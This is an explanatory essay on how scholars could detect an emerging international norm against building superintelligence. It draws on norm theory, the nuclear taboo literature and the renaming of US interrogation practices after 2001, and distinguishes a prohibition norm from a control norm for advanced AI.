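# How to tell whether an international norm against building superintelligence is emerging

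## What an international norm is and how researchers measure one

An international norm is a shared expectation about what actors of a given kind should or should not do. For example, states expect one another to spare military medics and not to plunder their neighbours. Expectations can't be observed directly, so international relations scholars infer norms from how governments justify their actions, what they rename or hide, what they write into rules, whom they punish, and what they give up to comply.

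Researchers can use the same traces to study whether a norm is now emerging against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing that norm from a similar one, which allows companies and states to build advanced AI as long as they test it and keep it under human control. Whether either norm would be good is a separate question. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink noted in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that ideas of racial superiority and imperial rule were once norms too.

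### An ought, an actor and an act

In *What Isn't a Norm?*, the political scientist Michelle Jurkovich (2019) finds three parts in the standard definitions of a norm: a moral "ought", a specified actor, and a specified act that others expect of that actor. A community must share all three, and they must be precise enough for its members to identify a violator. Jurkovich argues that if any part is missing, scholars are studying something other than a norm and should use a different word for it.

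A habit differs from a norm because people don't feel that anyone ought to follow it. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, and nobody shames those who don't. A general moral principle does involve a belief about what ought to happen, but not about who should act. Everyone in a city may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, and the result may be no more than shared sadness, because nobody in particular is seen as having failed. Jurkovich thinks this explains why "sustainable development" has puzzled researchers who expected it to change what states do. Almost everyone approves of it, but there is no shared view of who has to do what.

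Law is easier to confuse with a norm, since a treaty usually names an actor and an act. But a law can exist without the shared expectation that a norm requires. Jurkovich's main example is the right to food. By January 2017, 165 states had ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises that right and makes governments responsible for it. Britain reported at least four million people without secure access to food in 2012, but other governments did not shame it at the United Nations. Jurkovich interprets this as a case of a law without a norm.

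Another important category for AI is the optional good deed, which philosophers call supererogatory. In April 2017, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. They deserved praise, but Jurkovich doubts that a state that failed to deliver its pledge would have faced any social penalty. Similarly, if a company is praised for delaying a powerful AI system but its competitors aren't criticized for carrying on, the delay is an optional good deed, so counting it as obedience to a norm would be a mistake.

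Jurkovich concludes that praise and high-minded explanations cannot establish that a norm exists, because they also accompany good deeds that are optional. Jurkovich considers the response to a breach both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink put more weight on what people say, because people who face a norm feel a need to justify themselves, and researchers can study their justifications. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea. The explanation was evidence that American officials recognised an emerging norm against the mines, since they would otherwise have had no need to explain.

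The two positions are closer than they sound. Jurkovich's objection works well against self-praise but less well against excuses, such as the American statement about Korea, because people seldom feel obliged to explain in public why they failed to do something heroic. Reactions to a breach are also somewhat weaker evidence than Jurkovich suggests. If a norm is so settled that nobody breaks it, there are no reactions to observe. A government may also punish a rival's breach mainly because it dislikes the rival.

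### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups that campaign to create a norm) try to persuade states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 convinced that armies should treat the wounded and those who care for them as neutrals. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. The campaigners had to overturn commanders' existing rule that captured medical staff and supplies were spoils of war.

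If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it quickly and often without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments do this because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it, which makes it powerful but hard for researchers to see.

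The clearest numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early meeting for women's rights in the United States. All twenty did so under strong pressure from a domestic movement. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some with little or no domestic campaigning.

Those twenty states were roughly a third of the states that then existed. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that the adopters must include some "critical" states, without which the norm's purpose fails. They concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or can predict where it will. Stimmer's *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (2025) uses the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, which seems about right. A third of the UN's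 193 members is about 65 states, and 65 states with no serious AI industry could endorse a ban on superintelligence without affecting anyone's ability to build it.

Support from critical states therefore matters more than the number of states that adopt the norm, and this requirement looks stricter for superintelligence than it was for landmines. The landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty, and each country that gave up its mines reduced the harm regardless of what the United States did. But a single holdout able to build superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban.

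Many campaigns never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol was powerful, and many of its organisers also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage, but it failed. Active, well-connected campaigners are therefore evidence that people are trying to create a norm, but little evidence that they will succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink also report a hypothesis that norms against bodily harm to innocent people do best, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. If this is right, a norm against superintelligence starts at a disadvantage, because the feared harm lies in the future and people dispute the steps that would lead to it. However, the hypothesis does not easily explain the prohibition on chemical weapons. Richard Price, who studied that prohibition, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states have not prohibited.

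The life cycle model has drawn a good deal of criticism. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that it confines norm entrepreneurs to the opening stage and places them outside government, when states and even individual presidents can be norm entrepreneurs. They also object to the assumption that a norm's meaning stays fixed once states have written it down. Later researchers added the "antipreneur", who defends the status quo by refuting the campaigners' claims and blocking precedents. Alan Bloomfield described Russia as an antipreneur on the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. When antipreneurs are active, a campaign can stall for years without either side winning.

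Norms can also grow out of practice, without a campaign. The reference article *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026) cites work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, which concluded that militaries can shape what counts as appropriate by developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The resulting norms may contradict commitments that the same governments profess. Similarly, years of open competition to build superintelligence could create an expectation that serious companies and great powers ought to take part, and anyone looking only for signs of a ban would overlook it.

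### Two ways to measure strength

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how far a norm has come along this path. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that assessments of the same norms vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. Two measurement schemes have been influential.

Michal Ben-Josef Hirsch and Jennifer Dixon set out the simpler scheme in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021). They define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea, and measure it with two indicators. Concordance is the extent to which states accept the principle in statements and treaties. Institutionalization is the extent to which they have built it into treaties, laws, organisations and procedures. The paper applies the scheme to two norms about how countries should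 deal with past atrocities. On their evidence, the norm of legal accountability, under which those responsible should face the law, dates from the early 1990s and is now strong. The norm of truth-seeking, under which societies should establish what happened, came later and remains weak.

Stimmer describes how researchers score concordance when a norm already has institutions supporting it. They examine how often, and in what way, international organisations and international campaign groups refer to the norm in their reports, and how these groups respond to violations. Stimmer objects that states' own reactions matter at least as much as those of the organisations, and that researchers have to decide what counts as a violation, which may be what the parties dispute.

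Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed the second scheme in 2019. They ask how robust a norm is, which for them means both that actors accept it in what they say and that it guides what they do. As Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise it, the scheme has four indicators:

- concordance, here meaning acceptance in treaties and discussion;
- third-party reactions, such as sanctions, to violations;
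- compliance, meaning consistent behaviour;
- implementation, meaning that institutions have taken the norm into their laws and policies.

Both schemes suit older norms better than ones that are just beginning. On Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's two indicators, a new norm that will eventually cascade can get the same low score as one that will die out, because treaties and organisations usually take years to form. Sometimes they come after the cascade. Women's suffrage, for example, spread through much of the world with no international rule or organisation behind it. The opposite error is also possible, since the right to food would score well on treaties but Jurkovich finds no norm there.

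Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's scheme would catch that second error, since a researcher who looked for third-party reactions to hunger in Britain would find none. But the scheme is hard to apply to young norms. Third parties can't react until they notice a breach, and compliance is nearly meaningless while no country can yet do what the norm forbids, because every country complies by default. Stimmer observes that the four indicators make sense for judging how a norm has changed since it emerged, which is a different task from detecting a norm as it emerges.

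Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also distinguish disputes over a norm's application, in which a party accepts the norm but argues about when and how it applies, from disputes over its validity, in which a party rejects its core claim. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms tend to weaken when their validity is disputed and to survive disputes over application, provided those disputes do not become permanent. A company that told its critics "our system is not superintelligence" would be disputing application, while one that said "there is nothing wrong with building superintelligence" would be disputing validity. The finding is less helpful for a new norm, because its validity is still being argued over. Stimmer adds that the two kinds of dispute are hard to tell apart in practice, because the researcher has to decide what the norm's core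 is.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, argue that researchers should examine the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of non-state actors as well as states. Their own study of international criminal law included ordinary publics, rebel groups and campaign organisations. A study of AI norms needs to include companies, since they do much of the building.

### Breaches, excuses and the danger of arguing in a circle

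People can break a norm without showing that it doesn't exist, as the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie explained in 1986. Drunk driving does not refute the rule against it, and would not necessarily do so even if half the population drove drunk. Much depends on how the community judges the violation and responds to it. So the things to study are violators' excuses, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and whether others accept them.

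After the unrest of May 1968, France imposed emergency restrictions on imports and asked its partners in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for "sympathy and understanding". They gave both, although nothing in the agreement justified the restrictions. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the episode showed that governments still shared an understanding of the rules, well enough for France to ask for forgiveness and its partners to grant it. Other scholars took it as proof that governments no longer respected the rules. Kratochwil and Ruggie knew that officials can manipulate what they say, so they thought researchers should handle statements as carefully as any other evidence. They also thought that where breaches are widespread, persistent and unexcused, researchers can judge from behaviour alone.

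A second problem arises when people do obey. Suppose that no company builds superintelligence in the next ten years. An observer could infer that a norm had restrained the companies, and then cite the norm to explain why they held back. This reasoning is circular, because the restraint is both the evidence for the norm and the thing the norm is supposed to explain. The companies might instead have run out of money, or their research might have failed. For this reason, Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it might explain. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count compliance as part of a norm's robustness, which is reasonable for a general assessment of the norm, but a researcher who then uses that robustness to explain compliance is making the same circular argument.

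Behaviour can still count as evidence of a norm when rival explanations predict something else. Useful cases are those in which an actor follows the norm although breaking it would benefit the actor and nobody enforces it. The campaign against plastic microbeads in consumer products, which Dal Mastio and Panizza mention among their environmental examples, provides weaker evidence. It spread fast partly because companies could adapt cheaply, and a phase-out that costs a company almost nothing reveals little about how strongly the company feels bound.

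The opposite mistake is to count both obedience and excuses for disobedience as evidence of a norm, so that almost any behavior seems to confirm one. Observers can avoid this by stating in advance what would count against the claim that a norm exists.

### Two candidate norms about superintelligence

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon have since argued, according to *Contesting the World* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), that researchers need to treat a norm's content and its strength as distinct. Content comes first here because the same evidence could support either of two norms with quite different content. A bid for superintelligence means a deliberate effort by a company or state to build it. Jurkovich's three parts of a norm then give the following.

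| | Prohibition norm | Control norm |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any company or state that could make a bid for superintelligence | Companies and states that develop advanced AI, and the governments that supervise them |
| Act | Refraining from building superintelligence, at least until stated conditions hold | Testing advanced AI, overseeing it and keeping it under human control |
| Ought | A bid is wrong however careful the builder | Carelessness is wrong, and building with care is acceptable |
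| Example of a breach | A company announces a bid and raises money for it | A company releases a powerful system that it has not tested |

A company that openly pursues superintelligence while submitting to every test and audit breaks the prohibition norm but follows the control norm. Most of what governments and companies do about AI safety, such as audits, risk assessments and evaluations before release, is evidence only about the control norm. These practices may also be evidence against a prohibition norm, since a procedure for approving powerful systems implies that some will be approved.

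The two norms are hard to tell apart when someone favours a prohibition until the builders can show that superintelligence would stay under control. This is still a prohibition if the builders must convince an independent body and meet a high standard of proof, but it is close to the control norm if they can certify their own systems. A statement such as "humanity must not lose control of AI" fits neither norm. It is a moral principle because it names no actor and no act, so supporters of both norms can sign it.

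Stimmer describes that kind of half-agreement by separating the two parts of an argument about a norm: the frame, which is the justification, and the claim, which is the action that follows from it. After long argument, the UN Security Council and the European Court of Justice agreed that people on a UN terrorism sanctions list have some right to due process. They still disagree about whether an independent ombudsperson is enough or a court has to review the listing. They share a frame but dispute the claim, and the arrangement has proved stable because neither claim flatly contradicts the frame. Governments could likewise agree for years that humans must stay in control of AI, but disagree about whether that means nobody should build superintelligence or builders should test it thoroughly.

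States can also agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. In 2011 Russia and China went along with a no-fly zone over Libya without accepting the Western justification, and Russia later resisted similar resolutions on Syria. Stimmer considers this kind of agreement unstable because it creates no clear expectation for the next case. Two governments might block the same AI project, one out of fear of superintelligence and the other to hold back a competitor, and an observer who looked only at the blocking would mistake the coincidence for a norm.

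Seven kinds of evidence can help to sort such cases:

- Justificatory discourse is the reasons that actors give for their conduct, which indicate what rules they think they have to answer to, and Nina Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons is the best-known example of reading a norm from it.
- Renaming and concealment suggest stigma, meaning social discredit that attaches to an act or actor and that even those who do the act feel.
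- Concordance shows how widely states accept a principle in statements and treaties, and whether the states that matter most are among them.
- Institutionalization shows whether anyone has turned the principle into treaties, laws, organisations and procedures.
- Third-party reactions are what actors not directly harmed by a breach do about it, from criticism to penalties.
- Costly compliance shows whether actors hold to a norm when breaking it would pay and nobody compels them to obey.
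- Falsifying signs are observations, named in advance, that would count heavily against the claim that a norm is emerging.

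## Nuclear weapons: reading a norm from how leaders justify themselves

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argued that deterrence is an incomplete explanation, because the United States also held back against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Tannenwald thought a norm against using nuclear weapons first was part of the reason, and looked for it in justificatory discourse, the reasons that leaders and their advisers gave while they were deciding whether to use the weapons.

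To avoid circular reasoning, Tannenwald defined the taboo as a belief about non-use, separate from non-use itself, and asked what the records should contain under each explanation for non-use. If only material factors mattered, officials would talk about escalation, retaliation, the supply of bombs, suitable targets and American interests. If a norm mattered too, some officials would count other people's outrage as a reason not to use the bomb, which Tannenwald calls an instrumental effect. Others would reason that using it was simply wrong, or not something Americans did, which is a substantive effect.

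The evidence comes from declassified documents, memoirs and interviews about four wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Tannenwald chose wars in which American leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, so deterrence could not easily explain their decisions.

### Who has to give reasons

In 1945, people who doubted that the atomic bomb should be used had to make the case against it. Most of the political and military leaders who knew about it assumed that they would use it on Japan as soon as it was ready. A few scientists and officials had moral misgivings, but they got little attention. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon of modern war. Years of firebombing cities had already weakened the older limits on attacking civilians.

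Five years later, advocates of using the bomb had to explain themselves. In late November 1950, with large numbers of Chinese troops entering Korea and American forces facing disaster, President Truman left the impression at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Earlier in November, a State Department officer had warned that world opinion would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one, even if the military results were identical. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military advisers, recommended against using the bomb except in the most compelling military circumstances.

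By the mid-1960s officials had to justify even thinking about using nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One would have used a nuclear explosion to produce only conventional effects on the target. Another would have exploded inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen had changed the harm while keeping the nuclear explosion, and the objection stayed the same, which makes this the closest thing to an experiment in Tannenwald's evidence. However, the account comes from Cohen himself, an enthusiast for such weapons who had lost the argument.

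A researcher has to compare two dates to use the burden of proof as a measure of a norm, because officials can expect to defend any drastic act. Using nuclear weapons needed almost no defence in 1945 and a great deal in 1950, and that change is better evidence of a norm than the need for a defence in either year. For superintelligence, the equivalent would be a shift from critics having to explain why companies should not build it to companies having to explain why they should.

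### Complaints about the rule

The most persuasive evidence for the nuclear norm comes from people who wanted to get rid of it. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, determined to end the stalemate in Korea. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 31 March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion at the time prevented the United States from using an atomic bomb, and he wanted every effort made to change it. Tannenwald reports that in the rest of that sentence, which stayed classified until 1996, Dulles complained about spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use".

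These complaints are hard to dismiss as public relations, because Eisenhower and Dulles were talking privately to advisers, and people seldom invent a constraint that they want to escape. Dulles also told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, in a private conversation that it was wrong to attach a "stigma of immorality" to any particular weapon (State Department, *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation*, 1953). Officials in the 1950s often expected the stigma to fade. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), for example, quotes Admiral Arthur Radford predicting in 1956 that the world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons.

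The record of 31 March also supports a less moral reading. Eisenhower's stated worry was the effect on allies, who feared becoming the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their fear was self-interested, and a president who accommodates it is protecting an alliance. Still, Dulles spoke of world opinion generally, and according to another State Department record, he relayed Winston Churchill's conviction that American first use would cause "world-wide revulsion". A smaller problem is that a council official drafted the March memorandum a week after the meeting, so "tabu" may have been the official's word.

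Generals also had military doubts. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, from a 1953 meeting with the Joint Chiefs, shows that General Collins was very sceptical about using atomic weapons on the Korean battlefield. The enemy was well dug in along 150 miles of front, and recent tests had shown that men in such positions could survive very close to an explosion. Eisenhower disagreed. According to another State Department record, he argued that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against the same dugouts.

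Tannenwald answers that the norm influenced such judgments. Officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, and those who opposed it tended to find none. Truman's reluctance had also slowed training and planning for atomic warfare on the battlefield, which made the weapons look less practical. This is plausible, but Eisenhower did not fit the pattern in March 1953. He conceded that there were few good tactical targets and still thought the bomb worth using if it brought a substantial victory. Also, if a shortage of targets or training can be a hidden effect of the norm, hardly any military reason could count as evidence against the norm's influence. The complaints are better evidence because they require no such interpretation.

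The leaders' justifications do not show that the norm decided the outcome. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean armistice talks collapsed. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry it out. Tannenwald therefore claims only that the emerging taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gained time.

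### Options ruled out before anyone weighed the costs

A taboo in the strict sense discredits people for even considering the forbidden act. Records from the Vietnam War come closest to showing such a taboo. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven military measures that might speed up progress. The last was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam, and the aide marked it "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen met administration officials to review the military options. They too concluded that using atomic weapons was unthinkable, and the notes show no discussion of why.

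This kind of silence is ambiguous, because officials also don't discuss useless options. But nuclear weapons had military uses in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. The risk of war with China gave American leaders a material reason for restraint, but they disagreed bitterly about how large that risk was.

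In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged a marine garrison at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared the study would leak. If they had been weighing only military factors, they would have needed the analysis, so stopping it suggests that other considerations mattered. But they feared a leak because of how other people would react, so this is an instrumental effect and gives little evidence of what the officials themselves thought was right.

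Richard Nixon is a clearer example of someone who obeyed a norm without believing in it. In 1969 his advisers planned a huge attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon probably saw nothing wrong in using nuclear weapons and held back because others did. His restraint could also have been ordinary electoral caution, since his chief of staff apparently opposed nuclear use because it might cost votes in 1972. But the two explanations overlap, because voters would have punished Nixon for using nuclear weapons only if many of them already thought it unacceptable.

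The Gulf War produced the most striking language but was the weakest test of the norm. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled telling the defense secretary that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". But the American-led coalition could win with conventional forces, so it gave up little by not using nuclear weapons.

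### Exceptions, and reasons given in private

People who claim an exception to a rule concede that the rule generally applies, as Finnemore and Sikkink argued about American landmines in Korea. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a nuclear first strike, except possibly if the Soviet Union launched a massive conventional attack on Western Europe. Eisenhower denied that there should be a rule against using atomic weapons, insisting that they were "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Both statements are evidence that people were aware of such a rule, but only Rusk's is evidence that the speaker accepted it.

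The breadth of a claimed exception matters, because a wide enough exception leaves nothing of the rule. Rusk's was narrow, and he thought the event that would trigger it was unlikely. An exception that covers everything the speaker already plans to do is much weaker evidence that the speaker accepts the rule. It also helps to know whether the speaker would let a rival claim the same exception.

Private records are useful because they show which reasons leaders still gave when they had no public to impress. American officials often sounded more principled in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect from hypocrites. Official policy relied on a threat to use nuclear weapons first, yet Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in the 1960s, said that he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first and that both had agreed. In December 1990 President George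 H. W. Bush decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, while his administration kept Iraq guessing with what Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". These officials had good reason to look more willing to use nuclear weapons than they were, so their private restraint was sincere.

A stated reason is therefore most credible when the speaker gives it both in private and in public. Where the two accounts differ, the version the speaker had less to gain from is the better guide. Reasons that officials recorded at the time, as in the minutes of 1953 and the notes of 1968, are also more reliable than later recollections. Much of the testimony Tannenwald cites about moral conviction comes from memoirs and late interviews, by which time abhorrence of nuclear weapons had become respectable. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing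 to do with nuclear restraint in Vietnam, which Tannenwald finds implausible.

Private records also reveal people whom the norm did not restrain. In 2017 the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents, released a collection on presidents and nuclear use. History News Network's *Cold War U.S. Commanders-in-Chief Repeatedly Expressed Aversion to Going Nuclear* summarises the collection's conclusion that powerful social norms, alongside military considerations, inhibited presidents but did not constrain some people, including officers who drew up plans for first use. Most comparable records on superintelligence will stay closed for years, so researchers will have to depend more on public complaints, claimed exceptions, shifts in the burden of proof and the occasional leak.

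### A tradition instead of a taboo

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts that something besides deterrence has restrained nuclear powers. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he calls it a tradition because he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for an act that governments have repeatedly discussed, planned and threatened. On this account, leaders held back largely because they feared for their reputations and did not want to set a precedent. Each time they held back, it became harder for a successor to break the pattern.

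Tannenwald concedes much of this. She accepts that the early norm was clearly not a full taboo, and that even in 1999 it was not yet fully robust. In her later article, she defends the word "taboo" partly by pointing out that leaders themselves used it from the early 1950s, when a tradition of non-use hardly existed. This is a fair point against Paul, because Eisenhower and Dulles can't have been describing a long precedent. But their use of the word shows only that they met strong feeling against nuclear weapons early on, not that they shared it. "Tradition" seems the better word for the restraint of Eisenhower and Nixon, who calculated whether using the weapons would be to their advantage. Many of the officials around Kennedy and Johnson refused to make that calculation, so "taboo" seems to describe their restraint better.

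The difference matters for a new technology because a tradition requires repeated occasions when someone could have acted and chose not to. Nobody has been able to build superintelligence and chosen not to, so any norm against it would have to begin with people's beliefs about building it, as the nuclear norm began with beliefs about using nuclear weapons.

### What surveys of the public can test

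A separate challenge comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give different groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few features of a taboo, and that its views depend largely on military usefulness. Respondents who opposed the nuclear strike mostly worried about setting a precedent, which seems closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

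The first figure shows some aversion, since most people avoided the nuclear option when it was no less effective. But they were willing to set that aversion aside for greater effectiveness, which a taboo is supposed to prevent.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a much harsher trade-off. According to Washington Monthly, they gave three nationally representative groups of American adults mock Associated Press articles about a war with Iran that resembled the end of the war with Japan. In the articles, a ground campaign would kill 20,000 American soldiers, and bombing Iranian civilians would avoid that campaign. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60 percent supported an atomic attack that killed 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent still approved when it killed two million. Support fell when another version offered an equally effective diplomatic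 settlement. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour nuclear use, according to Stanford News (2017).

These results cast doubt on a familiar sign of a growing taboo, the decline in Americans' approval of the bombing of Hiroshima. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that approval fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent in 2015. Respondents can disapprove of a past president's decision without giving anything up, but the Iran story made them choose between upholding the norm and saving American soldiers, and most chose to save the soldiers.

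Tannenwald was studying officials, and a norm can bind the people who make decisions, who answer to allies and know the history, even if most voters have barely thought about it. This answers only part of the challenge, because Tannenwald argues that the taboo worked through domestic opinion as well as through world opinion and personal conviction. The surveys don't measure officials' convictions, but they do suggest that leaders may have overestimated the resistance at home. A mistaken belief about voters can still restrain a president. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that perhaps half of American opinion opposed their nuclear policy, and he treated that as an obstacle.

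Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios strip out the political stakes and context in which people meet such questions. They ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so respondents were reacting to a real challenge to the norm from a candidate they might support or oppose. Their objection has merit because a real president who proposed a nuclear attack would face weeks of argument from opponents, allies and generals, which a mock news story leaves out.

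Later experiments tested the second route, world opinion. An American policy paper of 1950, NSC-68, had predicted that foreigners would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. The experiments, which Schwartz (2024) describes in Lawfare, were run in the United States and India. They kept the story the same but randomly changed which country used the weapon. People supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as use by their own, with support ranging from 37 to 54 percent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and the experiments don't show how people would react to nuclear use by a rival.

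The most recent follow-up, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, based on variations of the Iran story. They found no general human approach to nuclear weapons. Responses depended heavily on context, cognition and personal quirks. The researchers warn against assuming that decision-makers would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. That warning is reasonable, though online surveys are weak evidence of how presidents behave. Together, the experiments make the elite norm look more fragile, because a leader who wanted to break it could probably find considerable public support.

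The same caution applies to polls about AI. A large majority for banning superintelligence would show that campaigners have public support to draw on, but not that companies or governments feel bound by a norm against building it.

### Using a weapon and building one

The nuclear norm concerns the use of a weapon that already existed. Tannenwald points out that, unlike many taboos, it does not entirely forbid acquiring the weapon or openly preparing to use it. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while officials were beginning to feel inhibited about using them. Leaders needed weapons and a credible threat to use them in order to deter the Soviet Union. A norm against building superintelligence could not coexist with a build-up in this way, because it would prohibit the building itself.

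The nuclear taboo is more like the control norm than the prohibition norm, in that it lets states have nuclear weapons but restricts how they use them. If AI executives and officials agonised over how to use very powerful systems, and ruled out some uses as unthinkable, a researcher following Tannenwald's method could reasonably conclude that a norm exists. But that norm would be about use, and could coexist with a race to build such systems.

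The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons is a closer parallel. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would get the bomb because they saw it as simply the latest military technology, and few countries think that way today. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep their weapons pending disarmament, so it is a poor model for a rule that binds everybody. Preczewski also cautions, in *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, that norms do not necessarily influence decisions about possession the way they influence decisions about use, so Tannenwald's findings about use cannot simply be applied to possession.

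The decision-makers also differ. Eoin Micheál McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the process that established nuclear taboos could also stigmatise dangerous AI practices, but notes that governments tightly control nuclear weapons while private companies drive AI. Tannenwald could trace decisions about using nuclear weapons through one government's records. For superintelligence, many of the justifications that matter come from company executives, who also have to persuade investors and customers.

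A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, and after Hiroshima everyone knew what one could do to a city. Tannenwald calls the prohibition a "bright line" norm because crossing it visibly changes the world. AI systems improve by degrees, and experts may disagree about which of them, if any, counts as superintelligence. An AI developer would therefore find it much easier to dispute whether a norm applied to its actions than would a government that had dropped a nuclear bomb.

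## Torture after 2001: reading a norm from euphemism and secrecy

Most of the officials in Tannenwald's study were deciding whether to break a norm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials broke the norm against torture, then spent years hiding and renaming what they had done. Few people doubt that this norm existed, so the episode shows how officials behave when they break a real one.

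The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994. The convention covers severe physical or mental pain that officials intentionally inflict, or knowingly allow, for purposes such as getting information. It permits no exceptions, even in war. American criminal law also forbids torture.

### A narrower definition and a milder name

In August 2002 Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law, signed a memo that narrowed the definition of torture. To count as torture, physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and mental suffering had to last for months or years. In a second memo Bybee approved ten methods for use on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner the CIA believed was a senior al-Qaeda figure. One method was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face until he feels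 he is drowning.

The memos redefining torture show that officials took the criminal law seriously, but they are weak evidence of a stigma against torture. Officials would not have needed a new definition if they had felt entirely free to torture. However, interrogators risked prison if a court found that they had broken the law, and anyone facing that risk would want a lawyer's approval, whether or not they were ashamed. The memos were also secret, so they could not improve the government's image.

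The new vocabulary is somewhat better evidence. A Defense Department memo of December 2002 used the term "counter-resistance techniques". The CIA's phrase, "enhanced interrogation techniques", became better known, and in 2006 President George W. Bush spoke of an "alternative set of procedures". None of these terms suggests pain. By 2006 journalists had reported much of what the procedures involved, so officials could no longer hide the facts behind a mild term, but they could still use one to avoid the discredited word "torture". They also had a legal reason to avoid it, because torture is a crime and a president who used the word would have been admitting that his officials had committed it.

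Renaming a practice suggests stigma only if the new name sounds less objectionable than the old one. The US administration's name for all AI, "Super Intelligence", is grander than the old name, so it is not a euphemism.

### Secrets kept from enemies and from colleagues

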